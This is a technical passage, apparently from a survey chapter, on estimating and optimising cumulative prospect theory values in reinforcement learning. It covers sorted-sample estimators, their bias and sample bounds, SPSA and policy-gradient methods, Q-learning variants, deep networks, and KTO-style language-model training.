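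Brihaye and colleagues extend their coupon example to someone who finds two coupons and can use each for the safe or the risky bet. They report CPT values of 21.79 for two safe bets, 21.99 for one of each and 21.18 for two risky bets, and recommend one of each. With the parameters they list, the last two values should be about 21.89 and 20.49, which leaves the order unchanged. These plans all fix both bets in advance. A better plan is to start with the risky bet and repeat it only after winning €50, which has a CPT value of about 24.9.

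A nested agent chooses differently again, taking the risky bet first and the safe bet second, whatever the result of the first. When it values the first bet, it adds the safe bet still to come, which it counts as a certain €15.37, so losing €5 still leaves a gain overall. At the second bet there is nothing left to come, so a €5 loss counts as a loss again, even if the agent has just won €50. The agent takes more risk because of winnings still to come but not because of winnings it already has, which is an odd way to model a person holding two coupons.

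### Do people add up the rewards first?

The ICML reviewer who objected to applying CPT to the total also asked Prashanth and colleagues if the theory specifies whether "utility is accumulated first". It doesn't, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to choices between gambles that each ended in one sum of money. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a builder can always define a return and apply CPT to it. This shows that the calculation is possible, but not that people judge sequences this way.

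For money, adding up outcomes before judging them is at least plausible. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. His answer fits the whole-return objective, under which even two of these bets are acceptable, and contradicts the nested one. But he was only one person, and he might have felt differently after losing the first ten bets.

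Adding up rewards is a poor model of how people judge experiences. In the cold-water experiment from *Back to Bentham?*, most people chose to repeat the trial with more total pain. Psychologists explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst and last moments and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose a patient's pain stays at 8 for three hours. A fourth hour at 4 raises the total from 24 to 28 but lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6. Both the whole-return and the nested objective count the extra hour as a loss.

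The peak-end rule is therefore evidence against both objectives as descriptions of how people remember experiences. It would make a poor objective, since an agent could improve its score by adding an hour of mild pain to the end of a painful treatment. If people have good reasons to care about the order or grouping of events, the builder can include it in the reward. For example, commuters may mind one ten-minute stop more than ten one-minute stops, and the builder can represent this with a larger penalty for long stops before applying CPT.

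Applying the model to the whole return seems the better default for a commute or a savings plan, where people care mostly about the total. The nested form makes more sense when people receive each result separately and judge the next choice afresh, as a patient might after each course of treatment. Brihaye and colleagues mention a third possibility, a "dynamic" prospect theory in which the history so far affects each decision, but they leave open how the existing nested definitions relate to it. A builder who can't tell which form fits could describe a few complete sequences to users, such as a win followed by a loss, and ask which they prefer.

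## Estimating the human value from sampled outcomes

Applying cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to the whole return requires the probability of every possible total. A traffic simulator only produces individual simulated mornings, so the builder has to estimate the CPT value from the returns on those mornings.

Expected return is easy to estimate, because the average of the sampled returns is correct on average even with only a few runs. Expected utility is just as easy, since each return has its own utility. Under CPT, a single run can't be scored alone, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others. Suppose the best of a driver's five mornings saves her 12 minutes compared with the old lights. That saving gets a weight of 26%. If another morning had saved her 15 minutes, the 12-minute saving would rank second and get a weight of 11%.

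### Sorting the runs

Jie and colleagues treat each of $n$ sampled returns as if it had probability $1/n$, and put this sampled distribution into the CPT formula. The procedure is:

1. Run the policy $n$ times and record each return as a distance from the reference point.
2. Sort the returns from the worst, $X_{[1]}$, to the best, $X_{[n]}$.
3. Apply the gain utility to returns above the reference point and the loss utility to those below it.
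4. Give the best gain the weight $w^+(1/n)$, the second best $w^+(2/n) - w^+(1/n)$, and so on downwards. Weight the losses in the same way with $w^-$, starting from the worst.
5. Add up the weighted gains and subtract the weighted losses.

As a formula, with $u^+$ equal to zero for losses and $u^-$ equal to zero for gains, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{C}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u^+(X_{[i]})\left[w^+\left(\tfrac{n+1-i}{n}\right) - w^+\left(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\right)\right] - \sum_{i=1}^{n} u^-(X_{[i]})\left[w^-\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - w^-\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right)\right].$$

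Suppose five mornings under the new lights save the driver 12, 4, 1, −2 and −10 minutes. With the 1992 parameters, the calculation is:

| Minutes saved | Share in the plain mean | Utility | Decision weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 8.91 | 26.1% | 2.32 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.39 | 10.9% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 10.4% | 0.10 |
| −2 | 20% | −4.14 | 13.5% | −0.56 |
| −10 | 20% | −17.07 | 25.7% | −4.39 |

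The unrounded contributions add up to −2.15. The plain mean is a saving of one minute, so an agent trained on the average would count the new lights as an improvement, while a CPT agent would count them as a step back. Most of the difference comes from loss aversion, since the same utilities with equal weights of 20% would already give a score of −1.58.

The preprint by Prashanth and colleagues prints a slightly different formula, whose sums stop at $n-1$. For gains, this applies each weight to the next smaller return. In the example, the 26.1% weight goes to the 4-minute saving, the 12-minute saving drops out, and the score falls to −3.95. Even with straight utility curves and unweighted probabilities, the formula would give −1.4 for a sample whose mean is 1. *Bandit algorithms to emulate human decision making using probabilistic distortions* (2016) prints the same sum for gains.

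The slip matters most for rare prizes, because a jackpot that turns up once in 1,000 runs gets no weight instead of 1.4%. The journal version by Jie and colleagues runs the sum to $n$, which gives exactly the sample mean in the unweighted case. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) also runs the sum to $n$. The sample-size proofs in the preprint rely on an integral that equals this corrected sum, so the slip doesn't undermine them. An implementation copied from the preprint does need the corrected formula. A quick way to catch the error is to check that the unweighted estimate equals the sample mean.

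### How many runs the guarantee asks for

The guarantees start from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how much the sampled distribution differs from the true one. With $n$ runs, the probability that any cumulative frequency is wrong by more than $g$ is at most $2e^{-2ng^2}$, so halving $g$ while keeping the same bound takes four times as many runs.

If the weighting function's slope never exceeds $L$, an error of $g$ in a probability causes an error of at most $Lg$ in its weight. If the largest possible utility is $M$, the estimated value of the gains is off by at most $LMg$. The number of runs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for a plain average.

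The probability-weighting curves usually used to model human judgement are infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so there is no limit to how much they can magnify an error in a probability. Tan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the weighting function $\sqrt{p}$. Raising a probability from 1% to 4% adds 10 percentage points of weight, about three times the change in probability. Raising it from 0.01% to 0.04% adds one percentage point, about 33 times the change. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem, since at a level of 20% it magnifies an error in a probability at most fivefold.

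For steep curves, Jie and colleagues use a weaker condition called Hölder continuity:

$$|w(p) - w(q)| \le H\,|p-q|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The error in the value of the gains is now at most $HMg^{\alpha}$, and the number of runs needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-2/\alpha}$. Tversky and Kahneman's formula satisfies the condition with $\alpha$ equal to its parameter, which is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Halving the error then multiplies the required runs by $2^{2/0.61}$, or about 9.7, for gains and by about 7.5 for losses, instead of by 4.

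The starting point is also much higher. For gains alone and 95% confidence, the bound requires roughly these numbers of runs:

| Error, as a share of the largest utility | Expected utility | 1992 weights for gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 740 | 172,000 |

These figures would make CPT impractical for many simulators, but they are pessimistic for the 1992 curves. The proof allows the same error $g$ at every probability, whereas sampling estimates very small and very large probabilities more precisely than middling ones. The standard error of a sampled frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As $p$ approaches zero, this error shrinks in proportion to $p^{0.5}$, while the slope of the gain curve grows only in proportion to $p^{-0.39}$. The product of the two, which approximates the error in the weighted probability, therefore still shrinks.

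For returns within a fixed range, quadrupling the runs should still roughly halve the typical error. By direct calculation, if a loss has a 1% chance, the root-mean-square error in its estimated weight falls from 2.9 percentage points with 100 runs to 1.4 with 400. Jie and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on $\varepsilon^{-2/\alpha}$ across all weighting functions that meet the Hölder condition, but that class includes curves that are steep in the middle, where sampling is least precise. A builder who uses the 1992 curves should expect the number of runs needed to halve the error to grow by a factor closer to 4 than to 9.7.

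The bound doesn't cover Prelec's formula, although Jie and colleagues list it as one of the two standard choices. Near zero, Prelec's curve rises faster than any power of $p$, so no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. The estimate still converges when returns are bounded, but without this guarantee of speed.

Jie and colleagues have a better result for returns that take a limited number of values, such as delays in whole minutes. In that case, only the slopes at the cumulative probabilities that occur matter, and the rate goes back to $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the bound also grows with the square of the number of values, so it helps much more with a bet that has four outcomes than with a total delay that has thousands.

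Unbounded returns need more care because a single enormous outcome can dominate the estimate. Tan and colleagues describe a version that ignores utility beyond a cutoff, which rises slowly with the number of runs. It comes with a guarantee if extreme utilities are about as rare as under a bell curve. The long-tailed returns that most worry investors may not meet that condition.

### What small batches do to rare outcomes

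The CPT estimate is biased, as Prashanth and colleagues point out, whereas a plain average of five runs is noisy but unbiased. The bias counteracts the feature that distinguishes CPT from expected utility.

Suppose gridlock strikes on 1% of mornings. The 1992 curve for losses gives it a weight of 4.0%. A batch of 20 simulated mornings, like a commuter's working month, usually contains no gridlock, and the estimated weight is then zero. If gridlock occurs once, its sampled frequency is 5% and its weight 11.1%. Averaged over all possible batches, the weight comes to only 2.1%. The table shows how this average depends on the size of the batch:

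| Runs per batch | Chance of seeing no gridlock | Average estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 95% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 3.9% |

With one run per batch, the only outcome gets a weight of $w(1) = 1$, so averaging over batches gives ordinary expected utility. Small batches therefore pull the estimate towards expected utility, which has no probability weighting. An agent trained on batches of five would behave as though the people it serves barely overweighted rare events, whatever weighting function the builder chose.

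Averaging more batches doesn't remove this bias. Two hundred batches of five mornings still give gridlock an average weight of 1.3%, while the same 1,000 mornings sorted together give it 3.9%. If the policy stays the same, the builder should pool the runs before sorting them. During training, the policy keeps changing, so old runs go out of date. The convergence proofs by Prashanth and colleagues and by Lepel and Barakat both require batches that grow without limit.

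Rare outcomes also cause much of the noise. Take the driver who loses eight minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 28 on the tenth, with a ten-minute delay as her reference point. The true CPT value is −3.56. In 20 simulated mornings she will most often meet between zero and three jams, and the estimate depends heavily on which:

| Jams in 20 mornings | Average minutes saved | Estimated CPT value |
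|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −3.56 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −5.00 |

The first jam lowers the estimate by 3.57, about twice as much as the second. With 20 runs each, two policies that differ by less than 3.57 will be hard to tell apart, and one may score higher only because its runs had no jam.

The number of samples can also be misleading, because the guarantees assume that samples are independent. In their traffic experiment, Prashanth and colleagues use individual drivers' delays on each path as samples. Drivers on the same path in the same simulated run get stuck in the same queues, so 500 of their delays carry less information than 500 delays from independent runs. For a rare event that affects everyone at once, such as gridlock, the number of independent runs is a safer guide to precision than the number of drivers.

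Sometimes the builder knows the probability of the rare event because it is a setting in the simulator, so there is no need to estimate it by counting. The builder can simulate mornings with and without a road closure separately, combine the two sets of results using the known probability of a closure, and then apply the CPT weights. The estimate then doesn't depend on how many closures a batch contains, although the delays within each set still have to be sampled.

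### Smoothing the ends of the curve

The other remedy is to change the curve. Lepel and Barakat propose cutting off its steep ends and stretching what remains to run from 0 to 1 again. With $s$ for the amount cut from each end, the new weighting function is

$$w_s(p) = \frac{w\left(s + (1-2s)\,p\right) - w(s)}{w(1-s) - w(s)}.$$

Lepel and Barakat introduce the smoothing because their training method uses the slope of the weighting function and needs that slope to change gradually. The smoothing also helps with estimating the CPT value, because the smoothed curve has a maximum slope and therefore qualifies for the $1/\varepsilon^2$ guarantee. It works for both Prelec's formula and Tversky and Kahneman's. Lepel and Barakat leave the unsmoothed curves to future work.

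Smoothing changes the human model, mostly at the probabilities where CPT departs furthest from taking the odds at face value. For gains, with the 1992 parameter, the weights become:

| Stated probability | Original weight | $s = 0.001$ | $s = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 95.3% |

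Cutting 1% from each end removes more than half of the extra weight on a 1% chance and most of it on a 0.1% chance. In return, the steepest slope falls to about 5.6, compared with 14.4 when $s$ is 0.001. The number of runs needed for the same guarantee grows with the square of the slope, so the 1% cut needs between six and seven times fewer runs.

The lighter smoothing seems the better of the two. It changes the weights between 5% and 95% by less than two percentage points, and its largest proportional changes are at probabilities below 1%, which Tversky and Kahneman did not test. The heavier smoothing conflicts with weights that have some evidence behind them. If a builder can't do enough runs for the lighter one, reducing the probability weighting openly, or dropping it, would be more straightforward than keeping the 1992 model's name while smoothing away its predictions about rare events.

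## Training a policy on the human value

A trainable policy is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. In the traffic example, the controller scores each setting of the lights by a weighted sum of traffic features, with θ as the weights, and chooses higher-scoring settings more often. Nobody can write down the cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value as a function of θ, so the builder has to find good parameters from simulated runs alone.

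### Nudging every parameter at once

Prashanth and colleagues adapt simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a standard method for tuning simulations. One step of their version, CPT-SPSA, goes as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for each parameter $i$ to get $\Delta_i$, which is +1 or −1.
2. Simulate $m$ runs with the parameters $\theta + c\Delta$, where $c$ is the size of the nudge, and estimate the CPT value from the sorted returns.
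3. Do the same with $\theta - c\Delta$.
4. For each parameter, divide the difference between the two estimates by $2c\Delta_i$. The result is an estimate of the slope, the rate at which the CPT value rises with that parameter.
5. Move each parameter by a small multiple of its slope, and bring it back if it has left its permitted range.

Suppose two parameters have true slopes of 3 and 1. The method estimates both slopes as 4 if the coins agree, and as 2 and −2 if they differ. Each estimate is wrong, but on average they equal the true slopes.

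SPSA estimates all the slopes from two batches of runs, while changing one parameter at a time would take two batches for each parameter. SPSA's estimates are noisier, because the effects of all the other parameters get mixed into each estimated slope. With 1,000 parameters that each have a slope of 1, a single estimate of one slope has a standard deviation of about 32, even if the simulator is free of noise.

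The method needs only returns from the simulator, so it also works for a controller made of hand-written rules, such as "switch when the queue reaches twelve cars", where the builder tunes the thresholds.

### Why the batches must grow

Dividing by $2c$ magnifies any error in the estimated CPT values. In the earlier batches of 20 mornings, the first jam lowered the estimate by 3.57. If one batch contains one jam, the other contains none and $c$ is 0.1, that jam alone shifts every slope by about 18. Such errors even out over many steps, but the bias of small batches doesn't. A large $c$ would magnify that bias less, but it would compare two distant policies and could miss the slope at θ. The convergence proof therefore requires $c$ to shrink towards zero.

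With $m$ runs, the error in the CPT value is at most of the order of $m^{-\alpha/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the weighting curve's Hölder exponent (0.61 for the 1992 gain curve). The error in the slope is then of the order of $m^{-\alpha/2}/c$. Accordingly, Prashanth and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{1}{m_k^{\alpha/2}\,c_k} \to 0$$

as the step number $k$ grows. They suggest batches of $m_k = m_0 k^{b}$ runs and nudges of $c_k = c_0/k^{g}$. Substituting these gives

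$$\frac{1}{m_k^{\alpha/2}\,c_k} \propto k^{\,g - b\alpha/2},$$

which shrinks only if $g < b\alpha/2$. The preprint prints the inequality the other way round. A builder who followed it would have a bound on the error that grows as training goes on.

In the traffic experiment $g$ is 0.101, so $b$ must exceed 0.33, and the batches at step 200 should be about six times as large as the first. Instead, every simulation ran for 500 time steps. This probably did little harm, because the nudge only shrank from 1.9 to 1.1 over the 200 training steps. But the parameters had to stay between 0.1 and 10, so each nudge of that size produced two rather different controllers to compare.

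### REINFORCE with a different score

SPSA ignores which actions led to which results. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses this information. After each run it makes the actions of that run more probable, in proportion to the return. The gradient, which is the list of all the slopes, is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right],$$

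where $R$ is the return, $a_t$ the action at time $t$ and $h_t$ everything the agent has observed by then. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of the chosen action. Runs with high returns pull harder, so their actions become more common. The agent doesn't need to know how the environment works, because changing θ changes only the policy's probabilities.

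Lepel and Barakat, who revised their 2024 paper as late as 2026, prove that the gradient of the CPT value has the same form. The only difference is that a score $\varphi(R)$ replaces the return:

$$\varphi(v) = \int_0^{u^+(v)} {w^+}'\big(P(u^+(R) > z)\big)\,dz - \int_0^{u^-(v)} {w^-}'\big(P(u^-(R) > z)\big)\,dz,$$

where ${w^+}'$ and ${w^-}'$ are the slopes of the weighting functions. For gains, the CPT value is the area under the weighted probability of exceeding each utility threshold $z$. A run with return $v$ exceeds every threshold from zero to $u^+(v)$. If such runs become slightly more likely, the weighted probability at each of those thresholds rises by the slope of the curve there, and $\varphi(v)$ adds up the increases. With unweighted probabilities the slope is 1 everywhere, and the score is simply the utility.

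The algorithm simulates $n$ runs and sorts them to estimate the probabilities, then scores $m$ further runs and updates the parameters.

### One update by hand

Lepel and Barakat test the algorithm on a choice between a safe action that returns 2 and a risky one that returns 5 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose the agent picks each action half the time, and four runs return 5, 2, 2 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the same four runs for sorting and updating.

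With the 1992 curves, a return of 2 has a utility of 1.84 and a return of 5 has 4.12. Three quarters of the runs exceed any threshold below 1.84, and the weighting curve has a slope of 0.73 at 75%. One quarter exceed the thresholds between 1.84 and 4.12, and the slope at 25% is 0.57. The scores are therefore

$$\varphi(2) = 0.73 \times 1.84 = 1.34, \qquad \varphi(5) = 1.34 + 0.57 \times (4.12 - 1.84) = 2.65,$$

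and zero for a return of 0.

| Action | Return | Utility | CPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5 | 4.12 | 2.65 |
| Risky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Risky, average* | *2.50* | *2.06* | *1.32* |
| *Safe, both runs* | *2.00* | *1.84* | *1.34* |

Let the probability of the risky action be $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that θ is now zero. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is then +0.5 for a risky run and −0.5 for a safe one. REINFORCE estimates a slope of

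$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0 - 0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2\right) = 0.125.$$

The same sum with the CPT scores gives −0.005. If the agent adds the slope to θ, REINFORCE raises the probability of the risky action from 50% to 53.1%, and the CPT version lowers it to 49.9%. The utilities alone still favour the risky action, so the reversal comes from the probability weights.

### Stuck on the lower peak

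The CPT step is so small because the agent starts near the minimum of the CPT value, where the gradient is close to zero. The value is 1.84 if the agent never takes the risky action, falls to a minimum of 1.71 if it does so 56% of the time, and rises to 1.73 if it always does. An agent that starts above 56% moves towards always taking the risk and stays there, even with a perfect estimate of the gradient.

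Lepel and Barakat prove only that their algorithm converges to stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Such a point can be a local maximum with a lower value than the best policy. The guarantee for CPT-SPSA has the same limit. A builder should therefore train from several starting policies and compare the trained policies on fresh runs.

In their own test, the CPT agent learned to play safe with gains and to gamble in the mirrored problem, a choice between losing 2 for certain and an even chance of losing 5. Neither the ordinary agent nor one with a fixed aversion to risk did both. However, the test used a utility exponent of 0.6. With the 1992 median parameters, the sure loss scores −4.14 and the gamble −4.21, so the agent would take the sure loss.

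### What the policy gradient gains over SPSA

Using the actions helps most when there are many parameters. In Lepel and Barakat's bound, the number of runs needed for an accurate gradient grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Going from 100 parameters to a million roughly doubles that number, at 95% confidence and with everything else equal. The bound also contains the square of the run's length and a limit on the size of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and that limit can be higher for a bigger network.

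They also compared the two methods on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells, training each method ten times. The policy gradient's performance declined less as the grid grew. This matches the theory, but the largest grid had only 81 cells.

The batches still have to grow for exact convergence, because the estimates computed from sorted samples are biased here too. But this method doesn't divide the bias by a shrinking nudge, so any steady growth is enough.

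Under the bound, bringing the average size of the gradient below ε takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ runs each. That makes $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs in total, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many. Ordinary REINFORCE has the same rate, so the human model increases the number of runs needed but doesn't change how fast that number grows as ε shrinks.

Training can require many extra runs because the score depends on the slope of the weighting curve, which is harder to estimate than its height. The bound on the number of runs needed for sorting grows with the square of how sharply the curve bends. Smoothing away 0.1% at each end of the 1992 curve instead of 1% makes that bound several hundred times larger. The lighter smoothing was better for estimating the CPT value, but it may require too many runs in training. A builder could train with the heavier smoothing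 and then use the lighter one to choose among the finished policies.

Updates also get noisier when every run in the batch beats the reference point. Every score then includes the same large constant, because the curve is very steep at thresholds that all the runs exceed, even with the lighter smoothing. The constant's effect cancels out on average, but it makes individual updates vary more. Subtracting the batch's average score, a standard trick with REINFORCE, removes most of this noise.

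### Adding curvature

A zero gradient can also mark a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, estimate the curvature of the objective as well as its gradient, so that their algorithm can leave a saddle. They prove that it gets close to a point that is not a saddle after about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ runs. (Lepel and Barakat quote the exponent as −3.)

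Their objective, the distortion riskmetric, applies one weighting curve to the whole distribution of returns, with no reference point and no separate utilities for gains and losses. The proof also requires the curve's first three derivatives to be bounded, which rules out the 1992 curve unless the builder smooths it. The method also can't move an agent off a lower peak, such as the one in the two-action example.

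In a test where the agent walks along a cliff, adding the curvature raised the average reward slightly, from −14.1 to −13.6, for the same objective.

### Learning values step by step

An agent with a nested objective can learn a table with a value for each action in each state, and update it after every step instead of after every run. Borkar and Chandak's prospect-theoretic Q-learning is the version that needs the least computation. It has no probability weights, so it needs no sorting and makes one update per observed step. Its final values can depend on the initial estimates, so the builder should run it once with low initial estimates and once with high ones.

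Ramasubramanian and colleagues keep the probability weights, so their agent needs a sample of what may follow each action. In their CPT-SARSA algorithm, the agent repeats one action from the same state many times. It adds each observed cost to the estimated cost from the next state onwards, sorts the sums, and moves the table entry towards their CPT value. This requires returning to the same state repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot in a crowd. The agent then continues from the most favourable next state in the sample, so it gets little practice at recovering from bad luck.

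The sampling also changes the objective, because the algorithm sorts samples from different next states. It therefore gives extra weight to a 1% chance of gridlock, while the paper's equations do not.

The convergence proof for the equations relies on each round of updates shrinking any error by the discount factor. This holds only if the utility curve is nowhere steeper than 1, a condition missing from the paper's assumptions. If every step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and loss aversion multiplies costs by 2.25, the successive estimates are 2.25, 6.8, 16.0 and 34.7, and they keep growing. The paper's experiments avoid this because their utility has no loss-aversion multiplier. A builder who wants one can keep the estimates bounded by converting each CPT value back into a sure cost before reusing it.

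*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) proves convergence for a form of Q-learning in which adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value. Valuations with this property can capture key features of prospect theory, but cumulative prospect theory (CPT) itself doesn't have it. Waldner and colleagues change the learning even less in their repeated games, where Q-learning estimates ordinary payoffs and the player uses the human model only to choose actions.

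Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared their methods on a grid with four obstacles. The agent trained by CPT-SARSA hit the obstacle with the lowest penalty 0.01 times per trip. A second CPT method, which stores the policy separately from the values, hit it 1.87 times, and ordinary Q-learning hit it 29.82 times. The Q-learning agent probably hit it so often because it had not finished learning, not because of its objective. Hitting the obstacle carries ten times the penalty of an ordinary step, so an agent that minimised the average penalty wouldn't hit it 30 times on one trip.

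### Deep networks

A table can't hold all the states of a robot that sees through a camera, and a deep network has far too many parameters for SPSA. So in *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) train a deep network in two stages. They first train the whole network on expected reward with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Then they freeze every layer except the last, reset that one, and retrain it with SPSA on the standard CPT value, averaging the slopes from several rounds of coin tosses before each update. In their test, where a robot crosses a crowd, the last layer holds about 17,000 of the network's 1.7 million parameters.

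This assumes that a CPT agent needs the same features the network learned when it was trained on average reward. A very rare danger hardly affects the average, so the frozen layers may not detect its warning signs.

Their reference point falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the robot gets closer to its goal, to avoid rewarding a quick collision. If $f$ is the fraction of the way covered and $T$ the time taken, the reward is $f - 0.02T$ and the reference point $0.5 - 0.3f$. The gain or loss is therefore

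$$(f - 0.02T) - (0.5 - 0.3f) = 1.3f - 0.02T - 0.5,$$

which is what a fixed reference point of 0.5 would give if progress earned 30% more. The CPT robot was slower than the robot retrained on average reward and got further before colliding, but the extra reward for progress may explain part of that. It even earned a higher average reward, 0.432 against 0.418, so the other robot had not found the best policy for its own objective.

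Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, 2022) train the whole network at once with an algorithm similar to PPO. They sort the 30 runs in each batch by return and multiply each run's effect on the update by the slope of a weighting curve at that run's rank. Training took only 13% longer than with PPO. The objective weights the ranks of the raw returns with a single curve instead of separate curves for gains and losses, so it is not the standard CPT value.

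Another problem is that the update rule leaves out part of the gradient. The full gradient contains terms that link each run to the runs ranked above and below it. Markowitz and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that they average to zero for independent runs, but sorted runs are not independent.

All outcomes in the two-action example are gains, so with a matching curve this objective equals the CPT value. In a large batch with the same mix of returns, the shortened rule gives the risky action an average score of 2.40 and the safe one 1.02. It therefore pushes the agent towards the risky action, although the true gradient slightly favours the safe one. Subtracting the average utility from each run's utility, which the paper treats as harmless, makes the rule push towards the safe action instead. Pachal and colleagues use the same shortcut in their experiments, though not in their convergence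 proof.

The rule can still be useful in practice, although the best results came from a curve other than CPT's. In simulated robot-navigation tasks, Markowitz and colleagues tried a "pessimistic" curve that gives the worst half of the runs 69% of the weight. Agents trained with it earned more reward and had fewer accidents than those trained with CPT's curve, the plain average or an optimistic curve. They suggest that giving bad runs more weight keeps the agent exploring and correcting its worst mistakes. This is a reason to use pessimistic weights in training, whatever people's attitudes to risk.

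For a deep network and the standard CPT value, the most promising approach is probably to replace returns with Lepel and Barakat's scores. They have tested this only in simple experiments and say that larger problems need more work.

### Choosing a method

Before relying on any of these methods, a developer can test it with linear utility functions and unweighted probabilities, which should reproduce ordinary training on expected return. The final comparison between policies should use large, newly sampled batches.

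| Method | Objective | Problem size | Data needed | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT-SPSA | CPT value of the whole return, or of any simulator output | Tens of parameters | Two growing batches per update | Slopes keep changing sign; the result depends on the nudge size |
| CPT policy gradient | CPT value of the whole return | Many parameters in theory, small tests so far | Two growing batches of complete runs per update | Different starting policies end with different CPT values; one rare run dominates an update |
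| Policy Newton | One weighting curve, no reference point | Small networks | 200 runs per update in the tests | The agent settles on a lower peak |
| CPT-SARSA | Nested CPT | A finite table | Many repeats of each action from the same state | Values grow without limit |
| Prospect-theoretic Q-learning | Nested, no probability weights | A finite table | One step per update | High and low initial estimates lead to different policies |
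| Retraining the last layer | CPT value of the whole return | Large networks | Full PPO training, then many batches | The agent misses rare dangers that the frozen layers don't detect |
| Rank-weighted PPO | One weighting curve on ranked returns | Large networks | About 30 complete runs per batch | Adding a constant to every return changes the policy |

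## Human decision models in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings a learned model of human judgement into the training of chatbots. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give a higher score to the answer they prefer. The language model is the policy, and each answer is an action. Training then maximises

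$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The second term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It penalises drift, which could otherwise end in ungrammatical text that happens to score well.

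Both terms are averages, so RLHF changes the reward but still optimises an expectation. Training an agent on cumulative prospect theory (CPT) instead changes the expectation, without altering the reward.

The difference matters when bad answers are rare. Suppose the reward model predicts ratings out of ten. One chatbot always gets an 8. Another gets 8.1 on 99 answers in 100 and a 1 on the remaining one, which recommends a dangerous dose. Ignoring the drift penalty, RLHF favours the second chatbot because its average is 8.03. With the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 8, CPT scores the first chatbot at 0 and the second at −0.37. Without the probability weights, the second would score just above zero and CPT would favour it too.

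### From a thumbs up to a loss function

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based language-model training partly on prospect theory. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, uses prompts paired with answers that are each marked thumbs up or thumbs down. It needs neither a reward model nor comparisons between answers, which cost more to collect than these ratings.

The derivation starts by getting a reward out of the language model itself. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

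$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so the logarithm of new probability over old equals the reward divided by $\beta$, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. KTO uses this in reverse and takes

$$r_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

as the reward that the current policy implies. If training makes each of the 200 words in an answer 5% more likely, the answer's implied reward rises from zero to about 10.

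The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of all the answers the policy might give, which is the KL term. Generating those answers would be slow, so the algorithm instead pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero.

Next comes the utility curve. The exponent in the 1992 curve made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the S-shaped logistic function $\sigma$, which flattens in both directions from the reference point:

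$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\left(\beta\,(r_\theta - z_0)\right) & \text{after a thumbs up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta)\right) & \text{after a thumbs down.} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ over the rated answers, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reference point of zero and both weights at 1, the 200-word answer has a value of 0.73 if the user liked it and 0.27 if she didn't. Training raises these values by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable.

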